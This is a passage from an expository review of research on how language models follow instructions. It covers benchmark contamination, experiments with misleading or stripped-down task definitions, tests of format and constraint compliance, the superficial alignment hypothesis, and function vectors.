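FLAN nearly matched the supervised model at judging reviews, a task that needs little explanation. It beat the supervised model on trivia, but it has 137 billion parameters to the supervised model's 11 billion and can store more facts, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of instructions. On BoolQ, instruction tuning did not improve the pretrained model's performance.

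The gap between FLAN and the supervised model is most informative on MNLI, where people sorted sentence pairs into three classes. The instruction is easy to understand, yet FLAN scored only 51, compared with 92 for the supervised model and 33 for guessing. The labellers probably settled many borderline cases by convention, which a model could learn from thousands of labelled pairs but not from a one-sentence instruction. This explanation is a conjecture, but it fits the theory in which an incomplete description leaves a large error that examples can remove.

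Instruction tuning also helped when labels were available. Wei and colleagues used prompt tuning, which leaves the model's weights unchanged and adjusts only a short sequence of numbers added to the input. With 32 labelled examples of RTE, FLAN scored 83.0% and the pretrained model 52.4%. With the full dataset, they scored 91.7% and 82.0%. FLAN had not been trained on any task from RTE's cluster, so training on instructions for other tasks had made it quicker to learn RTE from examples.

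### Whether the held-out tasks were really new

The main objection to all these results is that the test tasks may have appeared in the models' pretraining data. This objection has two versions, and each requires different evidence.

In the first version, the test items were in the pretraining text, so the model may have memorised the answers. Wei and colleagues checked for this by searching FLAN's pretraining text for runs of about 13 words from each test item. They called an item clean if they found no match, and compared the model's score on clean items with its score on all items. Many items were not clean, including all but 14 of the 1,000 in ANLI's first round.

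The overlaps with FLAN's pretraining text mostly involved passages from sources such as Wikipedia, not the questions and answers. In DROP, no item had both its question and its answer in the pretraining text, and in SQuAD 2.0 only 5 of 11,153 did. About a third of the RTE items overlapped, but FLAN scored 84.1 on all items and 84.2 on the clean ones, meaning those without overlap. Excluding datasets with almost no clean items, only two had scores more than 1% lower on the clean items than on the full dataset, and both were text-completion tasks. Wei and colleagues caution that clean items may differ from the rest in other ways. Still, memorised answers do not seem to explain FLAN's scores.

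In the second version, the pretraining text contained other examples of the same task, which a search for test items can't rule out. Webson and colleagues raise this possibility themselves, noting that many websites list trivia questions with their answers, the same data someone would collect to train a model on trivia. They suspect that such material plays a large part in zero-shot performance. Radford and colleagues had also found accidental translation examples in GPT-2's training text.

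One reply is that comparing the model with its untuned version controls for pretraining. Both versions of T5 had the same pretraining, but instruction tuning raised the score on Super-NaturalInstructions from 30.2 to 62.0, so pretraining alone was not enough to reach the higher score. This shows that instruction tuning contributed something, but not that the model learned the test tasks from their instructions. The same rise would be expected if tuning had instead taught the model to recognise from an instruction which of its existing skills to use.

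Another reply is to choose tasks that are rare in ordinary text. Webson and colleagues chose inference partly because most people have never practised labelling sentence pairs but find the task intuitive. Without demonstrations, GPT-3 scored 34.6% on ANLI's first round, barely above guessing, and FLAN averaged 47.7%. Web pages rarely label sentence pairs in this way, but they contain many arguments in which one statement supports or contradicts another, so the underlying skill may still come from pretraining.

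BIG-bench gives similar evidence. The T0 models did well on most of the BIG-bench tasks they were tested on. The benchmark appeared after T5, so problems written for it cannot have been in T5's pretraining text. But two of the subjects it covers, logic puzzles and lists of common misconceptions, were on the web long before that, so these kinds of task were not new.

The objection therefore weakens claims about learning more than claims about usefulness. Someone who needs a dataset labelled doesn't care whether the model learned the skill from the instruction or from a web page. To find out which, researchers must either have full control of the training data or test the model on rules that no web page contains, as benchmarks with invented rules do.

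### Why these benchmarks stopped separating strong models

Wu and colleagues also tested ChatGPT on 1,190 items from the English test tasks of Super-NaturalInstructions. It scored 61.2, while their 11-billion-parameter version of Tk-Instruct scored 60.9 on the full test. The scores were close, although few people who used both models would have considered them equally capable.

The scoring method probably explains much of this. ROUGE-L scores an answer by the words it shares with the reference, so a good answer in different words loses points. Tk-Instruct had trained on 757 tasks from the same collection and could learn how short its answers should be and how to phrase them, while ChatGPT had to infer this from two demonstrations. Once models understand the tasks, differences in their scores increasingly reflect phrasing. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that copying the input can also score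 well on some tasks, such as correcting grammar.

Researchers also find it hard to tell which tasks were held out of training for newer models. The experiments of 2021 and 2022 depended on knowing which tasks were in the fine-tuning set, but companies seldom publish the data behind their current models. Super-NaturalInstructions has been publicly available on GitHub since 2022, with definitions and answers for its test tasks, so the training data of any model trained on later web text may include them. Such a model could score highly because it can follow new instructions or because it was trained on the benchmark.

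Recent studies therefore tend to generate their test tasks, as Lin and colleagues did in 2025 with tables of rules and Nguyen and colleagues did in 2026 with a message-sorting task. Generated tasks avoid both problems with the older benchmarks, because each answer is clearly right or wrong and there is no published answer key to memorise. But the message-sorting rules were new combinations of familiar properties, so the models that did well on them did not have to learn an unfamiliar kind of rule.

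## Experiments that remove or falsify the instruction

A model that uses the meaning of an instruction should behave differently when that meaning changes. If the instruction is missing, the model should do worse, unless the input or the demonstrations already make the task clear. If the instruction describes a different task, the model should perform that task and so score badly on the original one. Shuffling the words should lower its score to the extent that their order matters. Riveland and Pouget reasoned this way when they swapped instructions between tasks to check that their small networks relied on them. When researchers applied similar tests to pretrained language models, the outputs often changed much less than expected.

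### Irrelevant and misleading instructions

In *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?*, Webson and Pavlick (2022) worked mainly with RTE, a dataset in which a model decides whether one passage implies another. They wrote more than 30 templates of five kinds.

| Kind of template | Text added to the two passages |
|---|---|
| Instructive | "Are we justified in saying that" the second is true? |
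| Moderately misleading | Can the first be paraphrased as the second? |
| Extremely misleading | Is this sports news? |
| Irrelevant | A remark about boiling bonito flakes for stock |
| Null | None |

The correct output was always the inference label, whatever the template asked. Most of the models were fine-tuned on 4 to 256 labelled items in the same template, while GPT-3 received 16 demonstrations in its prompt. The models learned as fast with irrelevant templates as with instructive ones, but did much worse with null templates. Misleading templates slowed learning in some models, but GPT-3 did about equally well with every kind of template that contained text.

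These results are weaker evidence about instructions than they seem, because the labels contradicted the misleading templates. Given enough of these labels, even a model that fully understood the question "is this sports news?" should have learned to disregard it.

The zero-shot results avoid this problem. Only the T0 models scored well above chance without labelled examples. The 3-billion-parameter T0 did no better with instructive templates than with irrelevant or misleading ones. T0++, an 11-billion-parameter version trained on more datasets, did best with instructive templates, but it got 78% right when the template asked whether the second passage was grammatical, the same score as with a proper instruction. Every passage was grammatical, so a model that judged grammar would have answered "yes" each time and scored 52.7%.

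Webson and Pavlick also varied the words used as the two labels. After 32 labelled examples, a small model called ALBERT scored 22 points lower when "no" meant that the first passage implied the second and "yes" meant that it did not. An irrelevant question with "yes" and "no" as labels often worked better than a proper instruction with "cat" and "dog". However, the proper instruction never mentioned cats or dogs, so the model had to learn what those words stood for from the labelled examples.

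*Instruction-following Evaluation through Verbalizer Manipulation* (2023) specified the label words in the instruction, for example telling the model to answer "negative" when a review is positive. Across nine datasets, even GPT-4 had trouble beating random guessing with the least natural label words. Here the instruction contained the information the model needed, so the failure is better evidence that the model's learned associations outweighed the instruction.

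Webson and Pavlick considered two other explanations for their results. A model might understand an instruction but lack the skill to carry it out, or it might have the skill but ignore the instruction. They argued that ignoring the instruction could not fully explain the results, because models learned more slowly with null templates and with some misleading ones.

### People given the same prompts

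The argument from irrelevant templates depends on the assumption that people would do badly with them. Webson, Loo and colleagues tested this on Amazon's Mechanical Turk in *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?* (2023). Each participant answered one test item before seeing any others, and received no feedback. For the misleading instructions, the researchers chose items on which the instructed task and the inference task had opposite answers. In one, a passage explains that a male rabbit is called a buck and a female a doe. The participant must judge whether the sentence "A female rabbit is called a buck" has many words in common with the passage. The answer is "yes", but the answer for inference is "no" because the passage does not imply the sentence.

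People mostly followed the misleading instructions, whereas T0++ and Flan-T5, another instruction-tuned model, tended to perform inference anyway. GPT-3.5 also did this, but less. GPT-4 behaved more like people, although its results varied a lot between prompts. For example, when the instruction asked whether two passages had the same meaning, GPT-4 gave the inference answer on all five items and people gave it on none.

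People also performed inference when the instruction was irrelevant text. T0++ had scored 72% with a prompt that only complained about Middle English inflections, and Webson and Pavlick had found it hard to imagine a person doing the same. In the new experiment, people scored 79% with that prompt, compared with 83% for T0++ and 75% for GPT-4. The new items were easier than typical RTE items, so the 79% and the 72% are not directly comparable, but people evidently treat two passages and a yes-or-no choice as a request to check one passage against the other. Good performance with an irrelevant instruction is therefore not a sign that a model reads instructions differently from people, although it is a sign of this when a model performs the wrong task under a clear instruction.

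A small pilot with students suggests that people, too, sometimes abandon an instruction that the labels contradict. One student was told to judge paraphrases but got feedback for an inference task, and soon worked out the real task. When the instruction was to judge grammar, one student worked it out and another stayed confused.

### Instruction tuning with altered definitions

The experiments described so far altered the instructions for a model's test task. In *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?*, Kung and Peng (2023) altered them throughout instruction tuning to find out what models learn from this training. They fine-tuned a 770-million-parameter T5 model on Super-NaturalInstructions using three kinds of task definition: complete originals, simplified versions and empty ones. The simplified definitions listed only the possible labels for classification tasks and were blank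 for tasks that require free text. The empty ones were blank for every task.

Under one original definition, the model reads a story with two possible middles and gives the number of the one that makes the story incoherent. The simplified version is "Label: 1. Label: 2.", with no mention of a story or of which middle to choose. Models trained and tested with simplified definitions still did almost as well on new tasks as models that used the originals.

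Kung and Peng then compared the tuned model with a baseline that picks at random from the allowed outputs. On classification tasks, untuned T5 gave an allowed label 27% of the time and the correct one 13% of the time. After tuning on one item per training task, those figures rose to 97% and 43%, while random guessing was correct 42.6% of the time. With 200 items per task, the model was correct 52% of the time, so random guessing could match about three-quarters of its total gain in accuracy over untuned T5.

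Equal scores do not prove that the model was guessing, since it could have solved some tasks and failed others. They do show that a large gain on held-out tasks is possible without any understanding of the tasks. The same analysis helps explain T0's low score on this benchmark. Over a third of its answers to classification tasks were not allowed labels. When Kung and Peng restricted its output to the allowed ones, its accuracy rose from 34% to 51%, above that of their own tuned model under the same restriction, which was 47%. (They had trained that model on only ten items per task.)

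In another experiment, they kept the definitions but falsified the demonstration in each training prompt, pairing an input with a wrong output of the right form. With up to 50 training items per task, this made almost no difference to the final model. False demonstrations at test time did lower scores, mostly on analogy tasks such as "soda : can. water : ?", where the answer is "bottle". A model can thus learn to use demonstrations even when the ones it trains on are wrong.

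The prompts with altered definitions still contained two demonstrations, and the prompts with false demonstrations still contained the full definition. A model that can work out the story task from two solved examples does not need the definition. The experiment therefore shows that the definition added little to the demonstrations, but not that the model was unable to use it.

Larger models lost more without the full text. A 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model scored about three points lower when trained and tested with simplified definitions. Alpaca, a version of LLaMA tuned on varied instructions, lost 9.6 points on free-text tasks when only the test prompts changed, although each prompt still included a demonstration. Kung and Peng tested no model above 7 billion parameters and none trained on human preferences. They also point out that some understanding of instructions may already exist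 after pretraining.

### Which parts of a definition matter

In *Did You Read the Instructions?*, Yin, Vig and colleagues (2023) divided definitions more finely. Three of the researchers sorted the text of all 876 English definitions in Super-NaturalInstructions into eight categories, such as the main description of the input, added detail about the output, and the meaning of each label. The team then removed one or more categories from every definition and retrained the model.

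One task is to write a question about a story. Its definition, slightly condensed and reworded, is:

> You are given a summary of a story. Write a question whose answer is in the story. It can concern characters, events, facts or beliefs. Be specific, and use full names instead of pronouns. Some of the stories are film plots with actors' names in parentheses, but use only the characters' names. Ask about all parts of the plot.

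Without the added detail, it becomes:

> You are given a summary of a story. Write a question whose answer is in the story.

Such cuts removed 44% of the text across all definitions. The table gives ROUGE-L scores on 76 held-out tasks. Every prompt also included two demonstrations.

| Definition in the prompt | Text kept | T5, 770 million | T5, 3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 43.6 | 44.3 |
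| Complete, with the words shuffled | 100% | 45.3 | 48.6 |
| Complete | 100% | 47.6 | 53.6 |
| Without added detail | 56% | 48.0 | 52.2 |
| Without descriptions of the input | 67% | 50.0 | 51.6 |
| Without information about labels | 80% | 43.6 | 43.9 |
| Only the task's category, subject, type of reasoning and labels | – | 46.8 | 53.2 |

Removing the added detail lowered the larger model's score by 1.5 points and did not lower the smaller model's. Removing the information about labels hurt performance as much as removing the whole definition, even though that information made up a fifth of the text. A definition with its words shuffled gave the larger model almost half the benefit of a complete one, which means much of the benefit came from the vocabulary.

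The scoring method may explain why the added detail seemed so unimportant. Under ROUGE-L, a question that names an actor instead of the character would lose credit for only a word or two, so a model gains almost nothing by obeying that rule. The small loss shows that the detail did little to help models match the reference answers, but finding out whether they would have obeyed it requires checking each rule directly.

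Yin and colleagues also used a program to shorten the definitions. It removed one phrase at a time and kept the cut if the trained model's score on 100 items of the task did not fall. For the larger T5, 41% of the text remained, and the score on other items from the same tasks rose from 50.3 to 53.1. The program often deleted the main verb but kept 80% of the text that defined labels. Because the search used labelled items from each task, it could tailor the text to the model, which someone writing a definition for a new task without such items cannot do.

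### Format and meaning

Together, the two training studies show that part of the gain from instruction tuning on held-out tasks came from learning what an answer should look like. So if a tuned model beat an untuned one by thirty points on a classification benchmark in 2021 or 2022, some of that gap arose only because the untuned model did not answer with a label.

The studies leave open whether the models used the meaning of the instructions, and one result from Yin and colleagues suggests that they did. They divided classification tasks by whether the set of labels had already appeared in training. For familiar labels such as "yes" and "no", leaving out the list of labels made no difference, but leaving out what each label meant lowered scores by 13 points. A model that had learned only which words to output would not have needed those meanings. For unfamiliar labels, leaving out the list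 lowered scores by 16 points and leaving out the meanings lowered them by 6. One would expect these changes if the models used the definition to supply what they had not already learned.

The evidence also comes from small models, and its clearest findings concern classification, where a short list of labels provides a lot of information about the task. On free-text tasks, a complete definition raised the smaller T5's score by 1.9 points and the larger one's by 5.2. Yin and colleagues expected some of their conclusions to change for stronger models and for open-ended requests. They could not explain why removing label information lowered scores on free-text tasks, which have no labels.

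### Simple directives about labels

Later models had much more instruction tuning, and most could answer in a sensible format. In *The Atomic Instruction Gap*, Lim and Lim (2025) tested whether 20 instruction-tuned models, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, could answer in the requested format. They used four-option exam questions from MMLU, labelled the options with letters, numbers or Roman numerals, and included a matching directive in the prompt, such as "Respond with only the letter". An answer counted as correct only if it consisted of the right label and nothing else.

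| Model | Letters | Numbers | Roman numerals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 20 models | 42.2% | 63.1% | 32.6% |
| Qwen 32B | 79.9% | 79.6% | 78.7% |
| OLMo-2 32B | 71.1% | 72.3% | 71.6% |
| Llama 70B (one of two versions) | 47.5% | 80.6% | 8.4% |
| Phi-3 14B | 0.0% | 63.6% | 0.0% |

The questions were the same in each column, so Phi-3 could evidently answer many of the questions it got wrong with letters. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version with up to ten options, 99% of outputs were allowed labels when the labels were numbers, but only 51% when they were letters. Several models replied with a number even though the prompt asked for a letter. Adding three demonstrations in the right format produced no significant improvement on average.

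Lim and Lim conclude that instruction tuning fails to teach this basic skill. The averages support that for many of the models, but Qwen 32B and OLMo-2 32B scored about the same with all three formats, so the method does not always fail. Size alone does not explain the difference between models, since one of the largest had the widest gap.

Deleting the directive lowered OLMo-2's accuracy by 36 points with letters and 34 with Roman numerals, but by less than 1 with numbers. The model had followed the directive and, without it, apparently fell back on other ways of answering. Deletion changed little for the weakest models because they had not been following the directive.

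Lim and Lim also kept the directive and labels but left the options blank. A model that simply picked a label would score 25%. The models averaged 23% when the labels were numbers, 14% when they were letters and 13% when they were Roman numerals. This result is harder to interpret because a model with nothing to choose from might reasonably answer the question in words or point out that the options are missing, and the scoring treats both as failures. The researchers tested only open-weight models, compressed to 4-bit precision to fit on one graphics card, so the results do not cover the leading commercial models of 2025.

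### Constraints that a program can check

Another way to test whether the details of an instruction affect the output is to use only details that software can verify. IFEval, a benchmark from 2023, has 25 kinds of constraint, such as a maximum number of sentences. By 2025, models with as few as 2 billion parameters scored above 80% on it. Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, suspected that developers had trained their models on these constraints. They wrote 58 new ones, such as using two statements for every question, and combined them with real users' requests to make the IFBench benchmark.

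In July 2025, GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude 4 Sonnet and Qwen3-32B all scored below 50% on IFBench. They scored higher on IFEval, which suggests that they had partly learned its fixed list of constraints. The gap may also exist because IFBench's constraints are harder, as many require counting or rearranging words while writing. A model could interpret an instruction to write two statements for every question correctly and still get the ratio wrong.

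Training on some constraints improved performance on others. Pyatkin and colleagues used reinforcement learning, in which a program rewarded a model for each constraint it satisfied. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on the IFEval constraints and 29 others. Its score rose from 81.1 to 92.2 on IFEval and from 25.5 to 44.6 on IFBench, which contains none of the training constraints. As in the experiments with rewriting rules and task collections, training on a larger variety of constraints helped.

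What the models learned was partly tied to the numbers they saw in training. In one experiment, the limit in "at most N sentences" was between 20 and 40 in training but between 1 and 20 in the test. These models did consistently worse than models whose training covered the test range. A model that fully understood "at most N" would not need practice with each range, though writing a short answer may be a different skill from stopping at 40 sentences.

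The training also changed which part of a request took priority. When asked for a tiramisu recipe in which no word occurs twice, many models write a good recipe but break the rule, whereas the trained models tended to follow the rule and write a worse recipe. Following instructions more literally made the 8-billion-parameter model less useful, and its score on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, fell from 33.5 to 21.3.

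### Instructions that go against habit

If a model would have done what an instruction asks anyway, its compliance is not evidence that the instruction had any effect. *Inverse IFEval* (2025), from ByteDance and several Chinese universities, therefore uses requests that contradict the habits models learn in fine-tuning. Its 1,012 items in Chinese and English fall into eight types, including code without comments, answers with deliberate mistakes, and advice without lists or paragraph breaks. Other language models graded the answers, and in a check they agreed with human experts 98% of the time. The table gives scores on the English items in September 2025.

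| Model | All eight types | Unusual formatting | Deliberately wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 (high) | 75.7 | 68.4 | 78.9 |
| GPT-5 (high) | 73.7 | 72.7 | 75.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70.6 | 56.6 | 86.0 |
| Claude 4 Opus (thinking) | 67.2 | 47.5 | 90.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 50.3 | 44.8 | 30.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 34.4 | 30.3 | 0.0 |

The best models of that time followed about three-quarters of these instructions, so the wording controlled much of their output. Models that reasoned before answering did better than similar models that did not; the larger Qwen3 scored 54.2 with reasoning and 40.3 without. DeepSeek-V3.1 scored zero for deliberate mistakes, but it probably understood at least some of the requests, since it scored 72 on code without comments. It may have been trained too firmly to give correct answers. That would be a failure of compliance, which Webson and Pavlick had distinguished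 from a failure of understanding.

These models are more than a year old, and their scores reflect the state of models in 2025. Nguyen and colleagues found in 2026 that two newer models, GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.6, adjusted almost ideally to a change in a description's stated precision when they used reasoning.

### Why sensitivity is not enough

Webson and Pavlick called differences between kinds of template "necessary—but not sufficient" for understanding. If a model can do two tasks but its output stays the same when the instruction switches from one to the other, it is not using the instruction. But an output can also change for reasons that have little to do with the task. The models that Lim and Lim tested were very sensitive to whether a label was "2" or "II", which made no difference to the question. A model's output should change when the meaning changes and stay the same when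 it doesn't, and most of these experiments check only one of the two.

Even a model that passes both checks might rely on a shortcut. If replacing "stronger" with "weaker" reverses the model's choice, the model may have understood the sentence or may have learned to associate one word with one behaviour. Nguyen and colleagues varied an instruction by a known amount, which leaves less room for shortcuts because the output has to change by the right amount as well as in the right direction.

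No change to the prompt can show where the skill came from either, because removing the instruction would make a model fail at the task whether it had learned the task from the instruction or in pretraining.

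## How much of the ability comes from pretraining

When a pretrained model carries out a task from an instruction, the instruction may have taught it the task, or may have selected one that the model had already learned from its training text. For some tasks, only selection is plausible. "Translate this sentence into French" contains no French, so the vocabulary and grammar the model needs must already be in its weights. Many everyday requests also name a skill without explaining it.

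An instruction more plausibly teaches the model something new when it states a rule that someone has just made up. In the message-sorting experiment of Nguyen and colleagues, the specific note narrowed an invented rule to two possibilities, and the model could not have read on any web page which rule the researchers had picked. The model had to know what a payment request is, but so would a person who received the same note.

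The claim that the ability "comes from pretraining" can mean that the model learned the task itself during pretraining, or that it gained a general ability to act on descriptions of tasks. Either would let the model follow instructions after very little further training, so we can't tell which happened from experiments that only show how little training is enough.

### A thousand examples

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *LIMA*, proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis. It holds that a model acquires almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that alignment, the later training that turns the model into an assistant, mainly teaches it which style and format to use. If this is right, a small set of examples should be enough for alignment.

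To test it, they fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 1,000 prompts with good responses. They took 750 of these from websites, mostly the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange and the how-to site wikiHow, wrote 200 themselves, and adapted 50 from Super-NaturalInstructions. The prompts varied widely, while the responses had a uniform style.

Crowdworkers then compared the resulting model, LIMA, with other models on 300 new prompts. They judged LIMA's response equal to or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases, Google Bard's in 58%, and DaVinci003's in 65%. DaVinci003 is an OpenAI model trained on human feedback. LIMA also did better than a copy of the same LLaMA model fine-tuned on 52,000 examples.

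Of 50 test prompts that the researchers examined, 43 had a training example with a related format, such as advice or letter writing. The researchers also put together 20 prompts with no related training format. LIMA gave excellent responses to 45% of these and failed on 20%, compared with 50% and 12% for the original 50. In this tiny sample, LIMA's performance did not collapse on unfamiliar formats.

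### Training on responses alone

LIMA's training still paired each instruction with its response. In *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned two 7-billion-parameter models on the LIMA responses but replaced each prompt with empty text. They call this response tuning.

Each response-tuned model then competed with an instruction-tuned version of the same model on AlpacaEval, where another language model picks the better of two answers. Two equally good models would each win 50% of the comparisons. The response-tuned models won about 43% of them, and the pretrained models won less than 5%.

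A pretrained model already seems able to match responses to instructions. Hewitt and colleagues tested this with two good responses, one written for the given instruction and one for a different instruction. Pretrained Llama-2 gave the matching response the higher probability 80.4% of the time, and the instruction-tuned version did so 77.4% of the time. The pretrained model fails in practice because text that is not a response at all can be more probable than either response, as when GPT-2 continued its prompts in the Turking Test. Response tuning makes responses in general more likely, while the ability to match them to instructions comes from pretraining.

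Some responses begin by restating the request, which might have shown the model how responses relate to requests. With most of these restatements removed, the response-tuned OLMo model still won 43.3% of the time.

They also fine-tuned models on a single narrow task, such as writing a poem from its title. The table shows win rates against the instruction-tuned version of each model.

| Training | Llama-2 7B | OLMo 7B |
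|---|---|---|
| None (pretrained model) | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| Responses without instructions | 43.3% | 43.7% |
| Maths word problems | 23.7% | 30.3% |
| Poems | 22.9% | 21.9% |
| Short Python programs | 16.9% | 10.4% |
| Recipes | 14.6% | 21.5% |
| Chess games | 2.1% | 6.3% |

A model fine-tuned only on maths problems answered a question about the names of US states in ordinary sentences, although it wrongly said Kentucky was named after a "Col. James Kent". It used the maths format mainly when the request looked like a maths problem. Models fine-tuned on chess games were the exception. They answered almost every request with a chess game, perhaps because nearly all games open with one of a few moves.

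Hewitt and colleagues wrote three rules by hand and used them to adjust the word probabilities of pretrained Llama-2, without further training. The rules make a response more likely to end as it gets longer, penalise repeated words, and change the probabilities of 15 specific words and symbols. With the rules, the model won 24.4% of comparisons. The rules contain nothing about any particular task, so the model cannot have learned how to do a task from them.

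All these comparisons were against a small model with about a thousand training examples, so a 24% win rate is a modest result. The pretrained models may also have already seen instruction data, since developers increasingly mix it into pretraining. Llama-2's developers do not confirm that they left it out. OLMo's developers did not deliberately include any, however, and its results were similar.

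### What a thousand examples do not supply

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, fine-tuned Llama and Mistral models on increasing numbers of examples for maths, coding, instruction following and multi-step reasoning. They scored the models on whether their answers were correct. Accuracy kept rising roughly as a power of the number of examples. Formatting errors levelled off after about 100 examples, while reasoning errors continued to fall.

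One of their comparisons weakens the earlier evidence considerably. They trained one copy of Llama-3 8B on the LIMA examples and another on 1,000 maths problems. On GSM8K, a test of school-level word problems, the LIMA copy got 14.7% right and the maths copy 46.5%. When GPT-4o judged the answers, it preferred the LIMA copy's in 84.4% of cases and the maths copy's in 0.24%. Preference judgements, which were used to score both LIMA and response tuning, can evidently reward an assistant-like style over a correct answer. On the multi-step questions, however, the same judge favoured the more accurate model.

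Raghavendra and colleagues conclude that the hypothesis is at best an oversimplification. But a rise in maths scores does not show that the model lacked the skill before. Worked solutions might teach a model to reason better, or to apply reasoning it could already do, and the researchers allow for both. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) centres on this distinction. It argues that fine-tuning on labelled examples can do either, because good enough demonstrations may teach the model behaviour it would not have produced by itself.

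### Measuring the missing information in bits

Part of the dispute is about what "superficial" means. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, define the complexity of a task as the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score on it. A program that solves word problems from scratch would presumably be very long. If the program can call on a pretrained model's weights θ, it may need only a prompt, some training examples or a small change to the weights. Its length is then the information that the model lacked:

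C(task at score δ | θ) = length of the shortest program that reaches δ using θ.

Nobody can compute this minimum, but any program that works gives an upper limit. Olmo3-32B reached 72.2% on GSM8K with a program of 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes), whereas the three pretrained models in the study had scored between 2.6% and 29.6% without help. A program of about 4,000 bits raised Olmo3-7B's English-to-French translation score from 22.6 to 34.4 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference translations. At the shortest lengths, the best programs were prompts that held a few examples, sometimes with an explanation of the task.

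Higher scores required much longer programs. Pretrained Olmo3-7B needed a program of about 5 million bits to reach its best GSM8K score of 67.6%. After post-training, which covers all the training between pretraining and release, programs longer than about 10,000 bits hardly improved the score. In this account, pretraining makes a good score reachable, and post-training shortens the program needed to reach it. The post-training data included the training sets for GSM8K and IFEval, which may explain part of the reduction in program length on those two tests. The framework is also consistent with the results of Raghavendra and colleagues, because a task can require a short program to score 70% and a long one to score 80%.

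These figures are the best quantitative support for the selection view. Five hundred bytes cannot contain English and arithmetic, so nearly everything the model used to solve the problems was already in its weights. But the measure does not rule out teaching. The rules of a new board game would also fit into 500 bytes, and a model that could play from them would show the same low complexity, even though the game had never appeared in any text.

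In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) trained probes, simple classifiers that detect a property from a model's internal activity, and compared them with the model's own answers. For statements with and without "not", the probes could tell true from false almost perfectly in every model, but several pretrained models did not use this information in their answers. Post-training corrected this. When the task was to tell whether a person or an AI had written a German text, post-training made the answers less accurate on average, although the probes still separated the texts well.

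In both cases, post-training mostly changed how a model used what it already represented, as the superficial alignment hypothesis predicts. However, in the two models whose developers had released intermediate versions, the weights responsible for the authorship result were in the early layers, so the change was not limited to the last steps of processing.

### How to extract a task from a model

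If an instruction selects a task, something inside the model should carry the selection. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, found a candidate for prompts made of demonstrations. Their method relies on attention heads, the parts of an attention layer that move information from earlier positions in the text to the current one. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) illustrates it with antonyms:

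1. Give the model many prompts such as "hot: cold, fast: slow, good:" and record what each head outputs at the last colon. Average each head's output over the prompts, which removes most of what is specific to any one word.
2. Shuffle the answers so that the demonstrations no longer show a rule. Run the model on a shuffled prompt, replace one head's output with its average from the first step, and see how much the probability of the right answer rises.
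3. Keep the heads with the largest average effect across tasks. For GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, these were 10 of its 448 heads. The sum of their average outputs for antonyms is the antonym function vector.
4. Give the model only "good:" and add the vector to its internal state about a third of the way through its layers. If it now answers "bad", the vector carries the task.

In symbols, the function vector for a task *t* is

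*v*ₜ = Σ *ā*ₕ(*t*),

where *ā*ₕ(*t*) is the average output of head *h* on prompts for the task, and the sum runs over the selected heads.

Across six tasks, including naming capitals and forming plurals, the vectors raised GPT-J's accuracy on bare inputs from 5.5% to 57.5% and the largest Llama 2's from 8.2% to 83.8%. These scores count only items the model got right with ten demonstrations. The antonym vector also worked inside ordinary sentences. When the prompt was *The word "x", means*, with a real word in place of x, GPT-J produced the antonym 1.5% of the time without the vector and 55.2% with it.

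The antonym vector is the same for every input, so it cannot contain the opposite of each word. Other parts of the model must supply "bad" for "good". The vectors also had little effect when Todd and colleagues added them in late layers, which suggests that they work by triggering computation in subsequent layers. These results are fairly direct evidence of selection, at least for simple tasks that the model can already do.

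The method does not work in every model. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) tested it on 40 tasks and found that the vectors restored performance in most models but not in Pythia 2.8B. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) reports that function vectors failed to induce tasks in Gemma 3. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) argues that researchers choose such vectors in largely ad hoc ways and accept a vector mainly because adding it has the desired effect.

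### Function vectors from instructions

Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, extended the method to instructions. They had a large Llama model write instructions for about 50 tasks from examples of each, such as "Map country names to their capitals". A prompt without examples has no labels to shuffle, so they replaced the instruction with uninformative text of similar length and probability. They used random tokens, passages from Wikipedia, and instructions for other tasks.

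In the best models, the vectors raised accuracy on bare inputs from below 20% to above 50%. This surprised the researchers, who had expected that instructions could be worded in too many ways to be represented compactly in a few heads.

But the heads were mostly different. The 20 heads that mattered most for instructions and the 20 that mattered most for demonstrations had only 7 in common in Llama-3.2 3B and 4 in Llama-3.1 8B. The researchers also built mixed vectors, choosing the heads with one kind of prompt and recording their activity with the other. All of these did worse than the ordinary vectors. Choosing heads with instructions and recording their activity with demonstrations usually worked better than the reverse, so the two sets are not interchangeable.

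Adding both vectors usually raised accuracy more than adding either one alone, which fits the common advice to give a model both an instruction and examples. In some models, however, adding the same vector twice worked about as well, so part of the gain came from the greater strength of the addition rather than from extra information.

The instruction vectors also depended more on post-training. In the OLMo-2 family, vectors from demonstrations worked at every stage, including in the pretrained model, while vectors from instructions improved after supervised fine-tuning and again after training on preferences between answers. Davidson and colleagues then added instruction vectors from post-trained models to the pretrained versions. In three of the models, the pretrained version nearly matched the post-trained one's accuracy, but the Llama-3.2 models gained nothing or did slightly worse. Where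 this worked, the pretrained model could evidently already do the task once it had the right signal. Post-training had improved its ability to produce that signal from an instruction.

### Where the two routes meet

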